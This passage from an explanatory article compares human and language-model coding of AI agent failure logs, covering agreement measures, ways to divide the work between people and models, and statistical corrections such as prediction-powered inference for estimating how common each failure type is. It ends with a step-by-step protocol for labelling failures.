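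J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one coder chooses "grading" and "feedback" and the other chooses "feedback" and "lesson planning", they share one label out of three, so the index is 0.33. The index averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so the models did much worse by the usual standard.

An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared pairs of label sets for the same message, without knowing who had written them. In 515 comparisons between a person and a model, the researcher preferred the person's labels 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences between models were larger. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's labels to a person's in 58.8% of comparisons, GPT-4o's in 39.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 37.3%.

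Human coders can agree on how to use a label and still be wrong. They agreed fairly well on when a teacher was planning an entire lesson, with an index of 0.50. But where a person and a model disagreed about that label, the expert supported 56% of the models' uses of it and only 32% of the people's. The coders had practised together over three rounds and may have settled on too narrow a reading. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to students' different levels, the expert sided more often with the human coders, supporting 86% of their uses and 27% of the models'. These percentages are rough because they often rest on fewer than 20 comparisons.

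Agreement among models also calls for caution. When all five models gave a label, at least one human coder's reading supported it only 63% of the time, and 32% of the labels that people used were not given by any model. A team that keeps only the labels its models agree on would lose much of what people notice.

The study's main weakness is that it relied on one expert, whose preferences may differ from those of other specialists. It is therefore weaker evidence that the models' labels were as good as the people's than that higher agreement does not always mean higher quality. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* reports a similar mismatch between agreement and quality in open coding. Three experts rated each other's labels, the labels of six small models, and reference labels that earlier coders had agreed on. The experts often rated human labels that differed from the reference above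 the reference itself, while some models' labels were closer to the reference but received lower ratings.

Coders can resolve some disagreements by discussing them. The two researchers in the Physics Lab study discussed their differences after each round, and their kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.76 by the third round. Their early disagreements probably came partly from an unclear definition of what it meant for a coder to have covered an idea. Other disagreements would remain even with clear definitions. If a failure has two real causes and each coder names a different one, a developer who sees only the label they settle on will miss one of the two things to fix.

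## How to divide the work between people and models, and correct the counts

Few teams can have people read every failure, so they have to choose which steps to give to a model. People can write the notes and let a model group them, write the codebook and let a model apply it, or let a model do all the coding and check a sample. In each case, people can code a random sample without seeing the model's labels and use it to correct the model's counts.

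### People write the notes and a model groups them

Husain and Shankar recommend this arrangement for product teams in their guide *AI Evals* because an agent that suggests problems too early can bias the expert. The expert may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would notice. In one example, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but doesn't include a tracking link. A model could easily pass this answer, since it is true and the support agent may have had no way to fetch the link. In the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar describes class demonstrations in which ChatGPT reads a trace and wrongly confirms that the assistant was correct.

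Once people have written their notes, a model can propose groups, but people need to check these too. The guide warns that a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although one is a stability problem and the other a speed problem. A model can also miss a category. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson in which ChatGPT turned a set of notes into categories and left out "Did not invoke tool". The course therefore has people sort the notes into the model's categories by hand, which reveals that the notes about missing tool calls don't fit any of them.

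*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Error Discovery, a tool that makes this work faster. An agent builds a page for reviewing traces and selects a varied sample. As the person writes notes, the agent updates the list of failure types and checks earlier traces for each new one, so a problem first noticed in the fortieth trace also gets counted wherever the agent finds it in the first 39. The agent then uses the notes to choose which traces to show next. The tool's instructions (ai-evals-course, *error-discovery*, 2026) restrict it to interactive sessions, so it can't run without a reviewer.

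After the first 30 traces, the agent also searches for failures like those the person has already described. This saves time on known problems but does little to reveal new kinds of failure.

Yu and colleagues went further and coded all 705 of their failures by hand. Apart from their concern about generic labels, they thought models would struggle to connect clues scattered across partial logs and long discussions. They also wanted a reference set without the random variation of model labels.

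Models may sometimes notice more than people. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 catches tool failures and reasoning errors in the company's traces that staff would overlook when skimming. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had needed dozens of narrow prompts for every step and still missed a lot. The report describes one company's experience and gives no counts, and skimming is a low standard for comparison. Still, it suggests that people should write their own notes first and then use a model to look for failures they missed.

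### People fix the codebook and a model applies or reviews it

With a finished codebook, a model can help label far more material than people could read. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) studied what AI agents spent their effort on when searching software for security flaws. They labelled 32,924 turns from 200 runs, where each turn is a single request to a model. Two people first coded 20 runs independently, with a kappa of 0.81. The team then used the agreed labels to write rules for a script, which labelled all the turns.

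Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reviewed the script's labels using the model GPT-6 Astra. It found that when an agent read code to test a suspicion about a flaw, the script often labelled this as general reading. Codex proposed 382 decisions over two rounds, and the team redrew the boundary and reapplied the rules. This changed 3,128 labels (9.5%), nearly all of them in the same direction:

| Activity | Share of tokens before the review | After |
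|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding code | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| Reasoning about the vulnerability | 4.8% | 17.3% |

Changing fewer than a tenth of the labels more than tripled one category's share. A team that checked only the labels' accuracy could have thought the problem was small.

Two people then blind coded 200 random turns and another 100 from near the redrawn boundary. The final labels matched the answers they agreed on for 94% of the random turns and 96% of those near the boundary. This check was especially useful because Codex, running an older model, was also one of the four agents in the study. Lu and Chen don't report the same check for the earlier labels, so it isn't clear how much the review improved accuracy.

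These labels describe what an agent was doing, which is easier to see in a log than why it failed. Coding the causes of the 67 failed runs was the part of the study closest to error analysis, but it had the weakest check. One author did all of that coding, and the study reports no agreement figure for it.

A model can also recheck labels for errors that people have already identified. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o apply six categories to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation evaluated software projects. The prompts had done well on a test set, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00. But when a person audited 60 of GPT-4o's positive labels for each category, the share that were wrong ranged from 8% to 53%.

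In some of the errors, GPT-4o had ignored part of the category's definition. In the others, the email only discussed a criterion, for example whether a rule really existed, without using it to judge a project. A coding model could make a similar mistake with failure logs by labeling a case as a date error when the agent wrote "the date may be wrong", then checked and found that the date was right.

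Dunivin and colleagues described both kinds of error in a second prompt. GPT-4o then reread each positive case together with the definition and the reason it had given the first time. It was supposed to withdraw the label only if none of its reasons held up. The team used this check on the four categories with the most errors:

| Category | Positive labels that were wrong | Wrong labels the check caught | Withdrawals that were right | F1 before and after |
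|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 84% | 79% | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 47% | 75% | 91% | 0.52 → 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 75% | 80% | 0.83 → 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 58% | 100% | 0.83 → 0.87 |

The model was able to correct its own labels, despite the evidence that judges favour their own answers, probably because people had told it which mistakes to look for. It would probably have been much less useful against an error that nobody had noticed.

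Only 15% of the first labels were positive, so rechecking only the positives took 85% fewer calls than rechecking everything. But this check can't find cases that the first call missed. Dunivin and colleagues suggest wording the first prompt to favor positive labels when positives are rare, and auditing a sample of the negatives when positives are common.

The gains may be somewhat overstated because the final F1 scores rely partly on the audited labels the team had used to identify the errors. The team also tightened the definition of a valid label after the first round, so some of the improvement may come from the clearer definition rather than the second call.

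### A model codes everything and people audit

AutoTraceGT, the pipeline by Lu and colleagues, does all the coding without people. Producing a complete codebook with GPT-5 mini cost $0.74 for the customer-service logs, $1.08 for web browsing and $1.91 for programming. Part of each figure is an estimate because the team lacked full usage records. They estimated that human coding would cost $3.33 per log, assuming eight minutes at $25 an hour. At the same wage, the four hours per case that Liu and colleagues needed for their programming logs would cost about $100.

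These prices don't include the audit. If a person spent eight minutes on each of 100 logs, checking them would cost $333, about 170 times as much as the most expensive codebook. Writing notes on 100 logs by hand at that rate would cost the same. Having a model go first saves little money on a small collection unless the team checks very little. It saves more on thousands of logs, although labelling them all would cost extra because each codebook used only 90 to 180.

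Lu and colleagues advise readers to treat the categories as "hypotheses for human review". A developer who sees a large category called "edit application errors" should therefore read some of its logs before changing anything. But reading logs from the model's categories can't reveal a kind of failure that the model missed entirely. To find such failures, the auditor also needs some random logs without labels.

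### Correcting a category's share

Suppose a team has 1,100 failure cases and wants to know how many involve a misread date. It draws 100 at random, and people code them without seeing the model's labels. The model codes all 1,100. It assigns the date category to 30% of the 1,000 cases that people didn't read. In the sample, it assigns the category to 32 cases and people assign it to 22. The model's share in the sample is 10 percentage points too high, so the team subtracts 10 points from its share in the rest:

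corrected share = 30% − (32% − 22%) = 20%

This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. If the model is poor, the intervals get wider.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for yes-or-no labels, which can be written as:

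variance = p(1 − p) / n + (d − b²) / m

Here p is the model's share in the large set (0.30), n is the size of that set (1,000) and m is the size of the sample (100). The average error b is 0.10, and d is the share of the sample on which the model and the people disagree. The two totals, 32 and 22, don't determine d. For example, if the model added the category to 12 cases where people didn't see it and missed it in 2 where they did, d is 0.14 and the variance is 0.00021 + 0.0013 = 0.00151. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this, or 7.6 points, so the interval runs from about 12% to 28%.

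If the team used only the 100 human labels, its estimate would be 22% with a margin of 8.1 points, so the model's labels for the other 1,000 cases add little precision here. If the model had made more errors in both directions, using its labels would have made the estimate worse.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

corrected share = people's share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the large set − model's share in the sample)

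With λ = 1, this gives the same 20% as before, and with λ = 0 it gives the people's 22%. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree, and the team can estimate it from the sample. These are the 95% margins for three models that would all have produced the totals of 32 and 22:

| Wrongly added / missed in the sample | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
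| 10 / 0 | ±6.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| 12 / 2 | ±7.6 points | ±6.2 points |
| 20 / 10 | ±10.9 points | ±7.9 points |
| Human labels only | ±8.1 points | ±8.1 points |

In the second row, the best λ is about 0.54 and the corrected share is 20.9%. The model's labels then help roughly as much as another 70 hand-coded cases would. That may be a good return for a few dollars, but 1,000 more human labels would help far more.

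An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the model's error rates. In the second row, the model found 20 of the 22 cases that people put in the category (a sensitivity of 0.91) and correctly left out 66 of the other 78 (a specificity of 0.85):

corrected share = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.91 + 0.85 − 1) ≈ 19%

The margin here is nearly 10 points, wider than with human labels alone. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that using the human labels directly works better for some combinations of error rates and true shares.

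### What the correction assumes

The most important requirement is that the team knows how likely each case was to enter the human sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, build their method, design-based supervised learning, on this requirement. The chance doesn't have to be the same for every case, but it must be above zero for all of them. The method starts with a predicted label for each case and corrects the prediction where there is a human label:

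corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

The correction applies only to the hand-coded cases, and the others keep their predictions. Suppose a team hand-codes half of the cases that the model put in a rare category and 5% of the rest. An error in the first group counts twice, because each coded case represents two cases, and an error in the second counts 20 times. This weighting lets the team collect more human labels where it needs them without distorting the total.

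This rules out samples of traces that an agent picked because they looked informative, since their chance of selection is unknown. It also rules out auditing only the positive labels, since the other cases then have no chance of selection. Such an audit can remove false alarms from a count but can't add the cases that the model missed.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. If people saw the model's labels first and stayed close to them, the two counts in the sample will be similar and the correction will be too small. The correction also won't remove mistakes that the people and the model share. A team that uses the sample to improve its prompt should draw a new sample for the correction, because the model will now do unusually well on the cases in the old one.

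Small categories are hard to correct. Suppose the model finds a cause in 2% of the large set. In a sample of 100 cases, it finds that cause in 4, while people find it in only 1. The simple correction subtracts the 3-point difference from 2% and gives −1%. This impossible result means the sample is too small to measure that category. Some newer methods need fewer human labels for the same precision. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates what share of news headlines contain misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with 742 for the next best. The interval also stays valid if a team checks it repeatedly and stops once it is narrow enough. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends keeping the model's probability for each category, since reducing these probabilities to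 a single label can make the corrected estimates less precise.

Estimates based on highly accurate labels can still need correction. Egami and colleagues simulated using labels that were 90% accurate to estimate how a label relates to other features of a document. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Developers do a similar analysis when they compare how often two versions of a product fail in a certain way.

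### How the choice of model changes conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such comparisons go wrong. The title refers to "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and treated the results from human labels as correct.

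The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The error rate was highest, approaching 70%, when a result was close to the usual threshold for significance.

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among these models and prompts. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one 94.4% of the time, and when there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it 68.3% of the time. Rewording a prompt can change a particular conclusion, but no style of prompt was reliably safer, and prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk.

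Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning reduced false positives to the intended level, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

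If the corrected share of date errors has a margin of 6.2 points for each of two product versions, the shares must differ by almost 9 points before the difference is statistically clear. A fix that reduces date errors from 21% to 15% would probably go undetected. Without a correction, the interval would look much narrower, but a team couldn't tell whether the product had changed or the labeling model had made different errors on the two versions.

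Baumann and colleagues studied political and social texts, using models from 2025 or earlier. Error rates for failure labels could be higher or lower than the ones they found, but a team that tries several models for labeling and reports only one faces the same temptation to pick the model that gives the result it wants.

### A protocol for labelling failures

The steps below combine practices from these studies with checks that remain untested. Each one targets a different fault.

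| Step | Fault it catches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blind code a random sample | Wrong shares, and reviewers who follow the model | Tested, mostly on labels other than causes of failure |
| Plant failures with known causes | Wrong diagnoses that all the models accept | Only proposed |
| Mix in successful cases | Invented causes, and behaviour that is common in successes too | Partly tested |
| Use a coding model from another family | Errors that related models share | Partly tested |
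| Keep a versioned codebook | Label drift and categories that grow too broad | In use, but its effect on accuracy is untested |
| Require quoted evidence | Labels with no basis in the log | In use, but its effect on accuracy is untested |
| Publish prompts and labels | Selective reporting of models and prompts | Recommended, but its effect is untested |

The team should finalize the codebook, model version and prompt before drawing the random sample. Two people should both code at least part of the sample, so the team knows how often people agree with each other.

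To plant failures, the team can take runs that succeeded and break something in each. It might cut the output limit, remove a tool or replace a retrieved document with an outdated one. The coding model then labels these cases among the real failures, and the team counts how often it identifies the right cause. Causes outside the answer are especially useful to plant, since models tend to attribute failures to the answer. If a model identified 14 of 20 planted causes, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 48% to 85%, so even a small test could expose a poor coding model. Planted failures are probably easier to diagnose than natural ones, so the test probably overestimates how well the model labels real failures. The team must also leave the planted failures out of its prevalence figures.

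If the model codes successful cases without knowing the outcome, the team can see which behaviours are specific to failures. When Lu and colleagues did this with their programming logs, they found that sweeping workarounds were associated with failure, and writing a minimal test to reproduce the bug with success. The team could also present a few sound answers to the model as failures to test whether it invents causes, though this test is still untried.

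A model from another company can label the same sample, and people can then read the cases where the two models differ. This won't reveal errors that both models make. Lu and colleagues tried Gemini but did not test whether switching model families makes the labels more accurate.

Whenever the team changes the codebook, it should record the reason and relabel the earlier cases. Lu and Chen's new boundary moved 3,065 turns from one category to another. If they had applied it only to later runs, the agents' behaviour would have seemed to change. After the blind coding, people should also check whether the model's quotations support its labels.

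The team should publish its prompts, the labels from both the model and the people, and every combination of model and prompt it tried. Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering the choice of model and prompt before the analysis. With both sets of labels, an outside reader can recalculate the corrected shares and see which categories depend most on the model's judgement.
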